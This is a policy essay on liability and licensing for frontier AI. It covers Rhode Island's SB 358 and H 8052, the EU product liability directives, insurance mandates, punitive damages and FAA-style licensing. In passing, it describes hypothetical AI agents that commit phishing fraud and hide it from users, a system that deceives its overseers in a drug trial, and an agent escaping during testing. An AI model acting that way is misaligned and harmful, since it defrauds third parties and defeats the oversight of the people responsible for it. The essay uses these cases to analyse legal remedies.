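In February 2025, Rhode Island state senator Victoria Gu introduced SB 358, a bill Weil had helped to design. In Weil's example, an AI agent told to start a profitable internet business sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done, so that even a careful user wouldn't notice. To prove negligence, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

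SB 358 would have made the developer liable. Its companion bill in the other chamber, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), sets two main conditions. The first is that the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. The second is that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

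Fraud and some other wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and many people doubt that an AI system knows or intends anything. The bill addressed this by letting the court presume the mental state it would infer if a person had behaved the same way. The developer could rebut that presumption.

Although the bill calls this strict liability, the developer could avoid liability by showing that the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. This is a little like an employer's responsibility for staff. The company pays if they do wrong at work, however carefully it hired and trained them, but not for every accident that happens while they are there.

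Gu told What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, that the bill focused narrowly on accidental harm. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists eight other senators as sponsors, all Democrats like Gu. On 18 March 2025 a committee recommended holding the bill for further study, and it died in committee in June. FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) lists no votes on it.

Representative Lauren Carson, who had sponsored the companion bill, introduced H 8052 in February 2026, published as the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new draft was broader in most respects.

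| | 2025 House text | 2026 House text |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have to pay | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of large modified versions | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system |
| Who could sue | Injured people who were not using the model | Any injured person |
| Effect if the AI matched a careful human | Defeats the strict liability claim | Defeats every claim, including ordinary negligence |

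The last row would actually have given developers something they don't have now. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a cheap test, and its medical model then makes a mistake that a careful doctor could also have made. A patient today could argue that the test would have caught the fault. Under the 2026 text, the developer would have a complete defence. So a bill intended to help victims would have taken away some of their existing claims. (The draft is also untidy. It applies the defence to a "covered model", a term it no longer defines.)

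The sponsors may have meant this as a concession, but it didn't win over the industry. TechNet (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, asked the committee to keep a negligence standard and to accept adherence to recognised safety frameworks as a defence. It objected that someone who released a model for free could have to pay for what strangers did with it. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, argued that whoever controls a stage of an AI system's development should be responsible for that stage. This principle is sensible for most accidents, but it doesn't help in the phishing example, where the user did nothing wrong. If the developer doesn't pay, the loss falls on the victims, who had no control over any part of the system.

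TechNet also claimed that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety. That is wrong, at least for a company that can pay its damages. A strictly liable developer would still run the $2 million test in the earlier example, because it prevents $5 million of expected damages. The developer would only lose credit in court for precautions that didn't work. TechNet has a better point when it says that such open-ended exposure would be hard to predict or insure.

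The bill had some public support. Rose (2026), a member of a local privacy group, wrote to the committee that a new industry shouldn't get special protection from the courts. But most of the people the bill would help are future victims, who don't write to committees because they don't know they will be harmed, while developers know what they stand to lose. Strict liability may always have this political disadvantage. On 26 March 2026 the committee also recommended holding H 8052 for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

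### Whether the threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour

Winning votes for liability would be worthwhile only if liability changed what developers do. Ball doubts that it does much about catastrophic risks. He writes that empirical evidence shows that liability is a weak incentive in such cases, because managers tend to ignore extreme and unlikely costs. He doesn't name a study, so this is more an informed opinion than a finding.

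For everyday harms, Ball worries about the opposite, that tort liability could halt the software industry's dynamism. The two views are compatible because a company can easily picture a hundred lawsuits over bad medical advice, and may become too timid as a result, while giving no thought to a disaster that has never happened.

Character.AI's restriction on users under 18 is the clearest sign so far that lawsuits can change an AI company's behavior. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that lawsuits can do this because long, expensive litigation is a threat whoever wins. But Character.AI was responding to a harm that had already happened, so we can infer little from its response about how a developer would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of something far worse.

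### Shields as a bargaining chip

Other proposals would limit developers' liability in exchange for safety measures. Frazier cites California's SB 813, a bill that would have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with standards set by third parties. Ball (2025) proposed a similar exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opted in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

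Ball wants a deal for a practical reason. Developers who fight for the status quo have to defeat liability bills repeatedly in Congress and fifty state legislatures, and even if they always succeed, a judge may extend liability anyway. That threat gives them a reason to accept standards. Lawsuits, which need nobody's permission, may therefore make it easier to agree on regulation.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a conditional liability shield would give companies less reason to exceed the required standard, and could keep safety practices from developing while the field is still young. They think a broad, unconditional shield would be a mistake. Weil would presumably dislike both kinds, since he thinks current best practices may not be good enough.

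A legislature can also pass a much more limited law. According to AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Utah's AI law makes clear that a company can't excuse a breach of the state's consumer law by blaming its AI. AEI prefers this approach because large companies can absorb the legal and insurance costs of special AI liability rules more easily than startups can. A law like Utah's mostly confirms what the law already requires, so few people have much reason to fight it.

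### Two European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Liability Directive and a revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive. A directive needs agreement from the European Parliament and the member governments, and each country then has to write it into national law.

The AI Liability Directive was in one sense the more modest proposal, because the Commission kept each country's fault rules and tried only to make them easier to use. Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. As Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains, a claimant who proved the other elements of a case could have asked the court to presume causation, leaving the defendant to disprove it. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over technical documents, even before a claimant sued.

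The EU did not reach agreement even on this proposal. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, work on it stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and members of the legal affairs committee then disagreed about whether Europe needed common rules on AI liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the directive. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* gives the Commission's stated reason as "No foreseeable agreement". In May the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and the withdrawal became official in October.

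The US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris shortly before the February announcement. Verfassungsblog says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal was already in trouble. European countries have long struggled to agree on tort law, which varies widely between them.

The revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and it applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical difficulties make a defect, causation or both excessively hard to prove, a court may presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product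 Liability Rules*). Courts can also order disclosure of evidence. Claimants in defective-product cases therefore get much of the help that the failed directive offered.

The directive won't cover many cases. It covers personal injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so someone whose money disappeared in Weil's phishing example would probably have to rely on national law. Businesses can't use it either, because only natural persons may claim (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). It is also unclear whether the directive covers an agent that escapes during testing, before the developer has put anything on the market.

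The revision passed and the AI directive failed, probably because it was easier to add AI to an old agreement than to make a new one. The revision updated a law that every member state had applied for decades, and it covered products in general, from medicines to phone chargers. The AI directive was new, covered only AI and would have affected national rules on fault.

Each country's legislature still has to implement the old agreement. By August 2026 Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their national laws, Freeman and colleagues report, and eight other countries had published bills. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline. The bills also differ. Germany's keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland's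 omits it. This difference matters for AI because developers will often say that nobody could have known about a defect. The patchwork Frazier describes can evidently arise under strict liability, even with a directive meant to prevent it.

Italy has adopted tools close to those in the withdrawn directive, and it didn't need another country's consent to do so. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts order disclosure of an AI system's logs and documents, and presumes causation when the harm stems from a breach of the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. These rules apply only in Italian courts.

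Incidents with AI agents have now reopened the question for the whole EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in a podcast interview that several members of the European Parliament see a legal gap when companies' experiments hurt outsiders (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). When Parliament debated this on 22 October 2026, the parties that normally support the Commission's president split. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a similar idea about liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Even so, the disagreement is much the same as the one that sank the directive.

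### Using liability law and changing it

Weil's argument conflates two claims that need separate answers. One is that people can use existing liability law without much agreement. This is true, and the ChatGPT suits are good evidence for it. A family in Lebanon and a pastor in Florida can both sue OpenAI even if they disagree about superintelligence or have no view on it.

The other claim is that a society can adopt better liability law without much agreement, and the record so far is against it. Like a licensing bill, SB 358 needed the approval of a committee, two chambers and ordinarily a governor, and it failed in committee. The EU passed the AI Act, a large body of rules made in advance, but did not pass a short directive on how to prove a liability claim. A few examples can't show that liability statutes are generally harder to pass than regulation. They do suggest that opponents fight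 liability statutes about as hard, because developers have reason to oppose any rule strong enough to change their behaviour.

Courts could impose the strict liability Weil wants without a legislative vote if judges decided that frontier AI was abnormally dangerous. But nobody can control when such a ruling would come, and developers who disliked it could ask a legislature to overturn it.

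## Harms too large for a company to pay

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) treats this limit as one of four considerations that determine whether society should control a danger through lawsuits or regulation. The others are who knows more about the risk, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run.

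AI companies know more about their models than outsiders do. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Liability may also cost less to run, since courts spend nothing on AI until someone gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to examine careful and careless companies alike. But individual lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) reports estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

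The low chance of a suit and a company's limited ability to pay both favour regulation over liability. A bank customer who never learns that a thief used AI won't sue the developer, and a company that causes a pandemic can't compensate the survivors.

Shavell thought that societies mostly choose sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. By that standard, courts can reasonably deal with a chatbot's bad medical advice but are poorly suited to an engineered virus.

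### Why a company would decline a worthwhile precaution

In Shavell's basic model, a company spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society is best off when x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. Under strict liability the company pays h after every accident, so its own expected cost is the same sum, and it chooses the amount of care that is best for society.

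A real company may escape some suits, and it can lose only what it has. If q is the chance that victims sue and win, and w is the company's assets, the company minimises

x + q·p(x)·min(h, w)

where min(h, w) means whichever of h and w is smaller. When h is larger than w, economists call the company judgment-proof.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could do $1 trillion of harm and its developer has $200 billion. A precaution costing $2 billion would cut the chance of that harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

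| Who bears the loss | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer, if every suit succeeds | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer, if half of suits succeed | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The precaution is worth $5 billion to society, well above its cost. But it is worth at most $1 billion to the developer, which is less than it costs, so the developer will decline it. A developer would need $400 billion in assets to break even on the precaution, or $800 billion if half of the lawsuits failed.

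Shavell's remedy for suits that fail is to raise damages from h to h/q. If only half of victims can trace a $10 million injury to its cause, those who can should receive $20 million, so that the company's expected payment equals the harm. Here the same rule would set damages at $2 trillion, but the developer would still lose only $200 billion, so the larger award would have no effect.

An AI disaster could conceivably cause a trillion dollars of harm. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a much smaller bill of $20 billion, his estimate of the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could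 each have paid that, while many startups would probably have gone bankrupt. It was less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid, because they might have needed to raise more money from investors just after a disaster.

Trout was surprised to conclude that insurance can help more with other problems than with judgment-proofness. In the example above, if the developer bought $20 billion of cover, victims could collect only $220 billion instead of $200 billion, and the precaution would save the developer and its insurer a combined $1.1 billion instead of $1 billion. So insurance can make much difference only if insurers change how companies behave.

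Several proposals try to repair liability without giving it up. Each brings in people whom an ordinary lawsuit doesn't need.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes making developers pay for a possible catastrophe before it occurs. Courts would award punitive damages, which are added to a victim's compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. A developer would owe these damages when its model caused harm the developer could pay for, but the same failure might have caused harm too large for it to cover.

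In Weil's drug-trial example, the AI system's deception caused $10 million of harm. The developer was lucky that the system's bad behaviour was discovered in a drug trial. When the developer deployed the system, it may have had little reason to be sure that nothing worse would happen.

In the simplest calculation, R is the chance that the system causes an uninsurable disaster, H is the cost of that disaster, and s is the chance that the same failing first causes a smaller harm that leads to a successful suit. Punitive damages of R × H / s then make the developer's expected payment equal to R × H, the expected cost of the disaster. This is Shavell's h/q rule, except that the victims of the smaller harm collect the damages, because nobody can sue after the end of the world.

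If R is 1 in 100,000 and H is $10 trillion, the expected cost is $100 million. If s is 10 per cent, the court in the drug case would add $1 billion to the $10 million in compensation.

Weil wants his formula to depend heavily on how closely the two dangers are connected. If the developer could have prevented the deception by training the system to be honest with its overseers, that training would probably have made a disaster less likely too, so the award should be large. But if the cheapest fix was to keep the system away from drug trials, a disaster would be as likely as before, and the award should be small. Without this adjustment, developers would have a strong incentive to prevent the incidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of disaster.

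Weil concedes that the proposal would work badly if developers expected few warnings. The formula has the same weakness, because the award grows as s shrinks. At an s of 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would be $1 trillion, and a developer with $200 billion would again be judgment-proof.

A single plaintiff can't bring this about. Judges would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and accept damages for a harm that never occurred. Weil doubts that they could make those changes for AI alone and thinks a legislature is more likely to do it. In the United States, even a statute might conflict with *State Farm v. Campbell*, a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive award in the drug example is a hundred times the compensation.

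Somebody also has to tell the jury what R is. A juror who thinks the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 would award a hundred times as much as one who thinks it was 1 in 100,000. Liability was attractive partly because it didn't require people to agree about catastrophic risk, but this proposal requires a jury to agree on an estimate of it.

The economist Robin Hanson's "foom liability" proposal avoids that question. Foom is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. Hanson would hold owners strictly liable and multiply the damages for each warning sign of foom that contributed to the harm, such as deception by the system or careless monitoring by its owner. If each sign tripled the damages, a $10 million harm with two signs would cost $90 million. A jury is much better placed to decide whether a system deceived its owner than to estimate the chance that it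 would have taken over the world. The multiplier would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are many other numbers that legislatures set.

### Insurance that grows with the model

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models could be. Before training, the amount would depend on the capabilities the developer expected, and before release, on what tests found. A developer that couldn't find affordable coverage would have to wait.

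Unlike punitive damages, the insurance requirement would not depend on warnings. But an insurer that can stop a training run by refusing a policy does much of what a licensing authority does. The plan needs a statute, insurers willing to sell the policies, and somebody trusted to measure capabilities. If it covered only one country, developers elsewhere could train without insurance. Even under a treaty, a government could approve an insurer that charged little and could not pay claims.

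Insurance also doesn't replace lawsuits, because an insurer that expects no claims has no reason to care how its customers behave. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a Californian policy report, objected to that report's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their own costs.

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell the policy for next to nothing. Under a more radical idea called apocalypse insurance, the developer would pay everyone it endangers upfront, in return for being allowed to take the risk. If people would accept $10 each for a one-in-a-million chance of death, paying eight billion people would cost $80 billion. At the same rate, a 1 per cent chance would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion, which is several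 times what the world produces in a year. If the risk is believed to be that high, requiring apocalypse insurance therefore amounts to a ban and would need about as much international agreement.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a more practical version, in which the government insures the disasters that private insurers won't and charges developers according to the risk. The premiums would work like a tax on risk, and the government could spend them on safety research. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer can cover $200 billion and the government would insure the other $800 billion. A fair premium would be $8 billion at a 1 per cent risk and $4 billion at 0.5 per cent. The precaution would therefore save the developer $4 billion in premiums and $1 billion in expected damages. This $5 billion total equals the precaution's value to society, so the developer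 would take it.

This is the neatest solution in theory, but it works only if a government agency can distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent one, and nobody has shown that any agency can.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can also make companies more careless because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and that this is most likely where companies were already taking too little care.

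He gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing from them in return. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to pay for fire prevention. AI safety research has the same problem, since a developer pays for it and rivals can copy the results. Weil conceded in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone doesn't solve problems of this kind. A single insurer covering all the leading developers might solve them.

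Trout expects little from a careless mandate and a good deal from a well-designed one.

| | The mandate Trout thinks would fail | The mandate he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Everyday harms, with catastrophes easy to exclude | Named catastrophes, which the insurer may not exclude |
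| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Insuring through one's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

The ban on subsidiaries matters because the largest technology companies already use them to insure themselves, and a subsidiary is unlikely to tell its parent to slow down. The large minimum puts billions of the insurer's money at stake, which gives it a strong reason to act before any harm occurs.

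Trout gathered from conversations with insurers that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout, but that cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million. He therefore wants the frontier developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to pool the risk, which would cost developers more. The American nuclear power industry has both a mutual and a pool of insurers.

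Nuclear power is also Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a risk with little history. According to his *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), by the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. That estimate was roughly right, whereas the latest government report at the time had put the rate at once in 20,000 years. However, AI models don't behave as consistently from one year to the next as reactors of the same design do.

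Trout works for a company that helps insurers cover AI, though it did not fund his research. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he suggested that insurers might regulate catastrophic AI risk more effectively than existing public institutions. The insurance lawyer Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are much less hopeful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on more than two decades of insurance against hacking, which they think did little to reduce it.

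Hacked companies mostly kept quiet, so cyber insurers had poor data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Past attacks were also a bad guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Most insurers judged a company's defences with a long questionnaire that told them little. They therefore based premiums largely on revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who kept investigation findings out of written records in case a plaintiff asked for them, which reduced what the insurer might have to pay but didn't make anyone safer.

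Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to recur with AI, and some to be worse, because there is even less agreement about which safeguards work.

Trout accepts part of this, but replies that cyber insurers have improved and that many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. AI is also cheaper to test than a nuclear reactor, since an insurer can hire people to attack a model and see what it does. He thinks even crude premiums would help, because they rise with the scale of a company's activity and so discourage it from doing too much.

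Trout's mandate addresses the complaint about questionnaires fairly well, because an insurer with five customers and billions at risk can send engineers to each of them. It doesn't address the complaint about missing data. Trout, like Schwarcz and Wolff, wants laws that make companies disclose incidents, so insurance would depend on lawmakers passing that regulation first.

A harder problem is that an insurer's losses are capped too. Under a policy with a $2 billion limit, the insurer pays $2 billion whether the harm is $2 billion or $1 trillion. The precaution in the earlier example would save it 0.5 per cent of $2 billion, or $10 million, so it has no reason to insist on a measure that costs $2 billion. It would insist on cheap measures, which may be worth a lot in a young industry. But the mandate Trout prefers is better suited to a disaster costing a few billion dollars than to one costing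 $1 trillion.

### Making rivals pay

Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student, proposed "shared residual liability", under which frontier AI developers would pay whatever damages a bankrupt rival could not. Similarly, when an American insurance company fails, a state association usually collects money from the surviving insurers to pay the failed company's customers. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, as judged by a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

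Suppose five developers have $200 billion each and equal shares, and one of them is considering the $2 billion precaution. It would still lose $200 billion in a disaster, and the precaution is still worth $1 billion to it. But the other four would now lose $200 billion each as well, so the precaution is also worth $1 billion to each of them. If each rival contributed $300 million and the developer paid the remaining $800 million, all five would be better off.

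The bargain resembles one between a smoky factory and its neighbours, but it is more manageable because it has only five parties. Each rival would still prefer the other three to pay, and would need to look inside a competitor's laboratory for proof that the precaution was real. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety standards and outside audits, share safety tools, and perhaps set up a mutual insurer like those that many large American law firms use. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that companies can cooperate without fear of prosecution.

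The arrangement could also make developers careless if they expected their rivals to rescue them. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has used up everything it has. He is not sure this is always wise, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with someone more reckless. Rivals could instead start paying before that point, with their money treated as a loan.

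Once running, this would give rivals a strong incentive to watch one another, but it would be hard to get adopted. A legislature would have to tell every frontier developer that it could lose everything because of a competitor's mistake, and the most careful developers would have the most reason to resent that. Foreign developers would also be hard to include. If one of the five were abroad and refused to pay, the fund would be $200 billion short, and that developer could still cause the disaster.

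### Ramakrishnan's qualified defence of negligence

Most of these repairs work best with strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) prefers negligence, partly because of how each rule affects a developer facing bankruptcy. If a disaster would bankrupt a strictly liable developer even if it were less severe, reducing its severity saves the developer no money. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, however large the harm, so taking care might still prevent bankruptcy.

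In Ramakrishnan's illustration, a developer with $5 billion has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below show the cost of each programme plus the damages the developer would expect to pay. The negligence column assumes that a court regards the advanced programme as reasonable care and makes no mistakes.

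| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's total, strict liability | Developer's total, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

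A developer would choose the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one, which halves the risk, under negligence. This advantage of negligence contradicts the common assumption that the stricter rule always produces more care.

Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his further claim that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. A developer that did nothing would expect to lose $100 million, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to spend $200 million on that programme, even if a court demanded it. The programme is by far the best for society, so negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem but doesn't remove it.

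Ramakrishnan also defends negligence against Weil's objection that courts examine how carefully someone acted, not whether they should have acted at all. Shavell's model supports Weil, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence, so it ignores the harm that care doesn't prevent and does too much of the risky activity. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who argued that nobody could have predicted what its model would do. He is probably right about juries, at least when the injury is shocking.

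Weil proposed subsidising the benefits that developers can't charge for. Ramakrishnan also objects to this, because a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model answers a particular question. Suppose a user asks about the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone misuses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse, however generous its subsidy. A subsidy for each useful answer would fix this, but it's hard to imagine a government administering one.

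His defence is conditional, because existing negligence law would leave some victims without compensation. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, for instance, the developer usually owes no duty to prevent a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. He would also let juries infer carelessness from the behaviour alone when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. The victim could then win without finding an expert willing to testify against the industry. Judges could make both changes gradually and without a legislature, which makes them easier to adopt.

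### How liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument applies to every liability rule. It builds on a worry he and his co-authors raised in 2024, that a company's safety research can become evidence against it.

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If it investigates and confirms this, it has to pay for a fix or release the model knowing that a jury may one day read its report. The report would help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm, and it could turn a claim for carelessness into one for recklessness, with the added risk of punitive damages. If the developer doesn't investigate, it might still lose a lawsuit, but the plaintiff would have much less evidence. However, a diligent developer can show the jury its research as proof of care, so liability also gives it some reason to investigate.

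Makers of chemicals, cars and medicines face the same temptation, but regulators can counter it by ordering tests and recalls. Frontier AI developers in the United States face only weak requirements of this sort. They also employ most of the people who could discover what their models might do, and some of the worst dangers are still poorly understood. Society therefore relies on developers to find risks they might later be sued for. Ramakrishnan thinks that learning about those risks may be the most urgent task in governing AI, and that liability hinders it.

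Strict liability would still give developers a reason to avoid creating evidence. Evidence of recklessness would still bring punitive damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become more valuable to plaintiffs, because causation would be most of what they had to prove. A developer might even let anyone download its model, a more dangerous kind of release, because there may then be no records tying an attack to the model. The developer could keep such records if customers used the model through its own servers. Under a negligence rule, the developer would at least have to worry that a jury would find the open release careless, a worry that strict liability would remove.

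The prospect of bankruptcy can increase the risk of further harm after a first disaster. A developer that expects to lose a lawsuit it can't afford has little left to protect, so while the case goes on it may race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Ramakrishnan considers several changes a legislature could make to liability law. A developer that failed to look for a harm, or hid one, could owe extra damages. Directors could be personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had never hired independent evaluators. Such rules would give developers a reason to investigate, but a director's fortune is tiny next to a trillion-dollar harm. He doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

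Ramakrishnan was more optimistic about tort law in 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. They are now appearing, and in June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Ramakrishnan still wants negligence law as a backstop, but he now also wants a law that requires developers to investigate and reduce such risks and lets officials or independent firms check their work before anyone gets hurt.

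## How a licensing regime works and who enforces it

Licensing goes further than the checks Ramakrishnan wants, because the developer can't proceed until officials approve. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The developer has to run certain experiments, and its licence depends at least partly on the results.

American drug law shows how licensing differs from liability. In 1937 a company began selling a liquid version of a common strep-throat drug after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before inspectors retrieved the last of it. A lawsuit could at best have compensated the families. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, thinks the United States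 may be at a similar point with frontier AI, just before a disaster that convinces everyone regulation is needed.

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) made an early, cautious case for licensing AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought licences could be excessive for the models of 2023 and would be justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. A government could license a model's development, its release, or both. They doubted that a release licence would be enough for a very dangerous model, because somebody could steal or leak the model before its release.

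### Salvador's five stages

Salvador bases his design on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration oversees a model through five stages, from first plans to public use, and the developer needs the agency's approval to move from each stage to the next.

Salvador's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, so a developer planning to use 3 × 10^26 must report the plan. The agency then appoints a board of officials and independent machine-learning experts. It can also call in a model just below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual design.

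Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the training data and the planned release, and shows that its data centres are secure against theft. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a margin of error. The developer has reason to predict accurately, because predicting too much means paying for safeguards it doesn't need, and predicting too little may get the training run stopped. The board could also order a halt if the model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and the developer expected it to improve much more.

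While the model trains, the agency and the developer work out the requirements it must meet for release. Comparable aviation rules are exact. For example, emergency lights must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody can yet write a rule that exact about whether a model will deceive its users, so Salvador accepts that early requirements may have to be closer to general principles. The agency can add special conditions for unusual designs, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380.

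The developer then runs the tests. The board observes some of them, repeats a sample without having to say in advance which ones it will choose, and has full access to the model's inner workings. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for permission to release it more narrowly. The licence lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.

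After release, the developer has to report incidents and keep testing the model, because new software built around it can make it more capable. Inspectors check that the safeguards are still in place. If they aren't, the agency can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke its licence, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Amodei's narrower version

Amodei also took the FAA as his model in June 2026, but he asked for less. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but unclear in what form or how to test for it, so a strict law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. By 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and Amodei thought binding rules could now be properly targeted,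 which is roughly the condition Anderljung and colleagues had set.

| | Salvador's design | Amodei's design |
|---|---|---|
| When the government can intervene | Before and during training, before release and afterwards | Before release and afterwards |
| Who tests | The developer, with the agency repeating a sample | A government agency, or private evaluators it authorises and inspects |
| Reasons for refusal | Any requirement set for that model, from bias to loss of control | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
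| What happens if the government does nothing | The model stays unreleased | The developer can apparently release it once it has been tested |

The last row is important if the agency is short of staff, because slow reviews would delay safe models under Salvador's design and allow the release of dangerous ones under Amodei's. The 1938 drug law had a weakness similar to that of Amodei's design, since it gave officials only 60 days to refuse a drug. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

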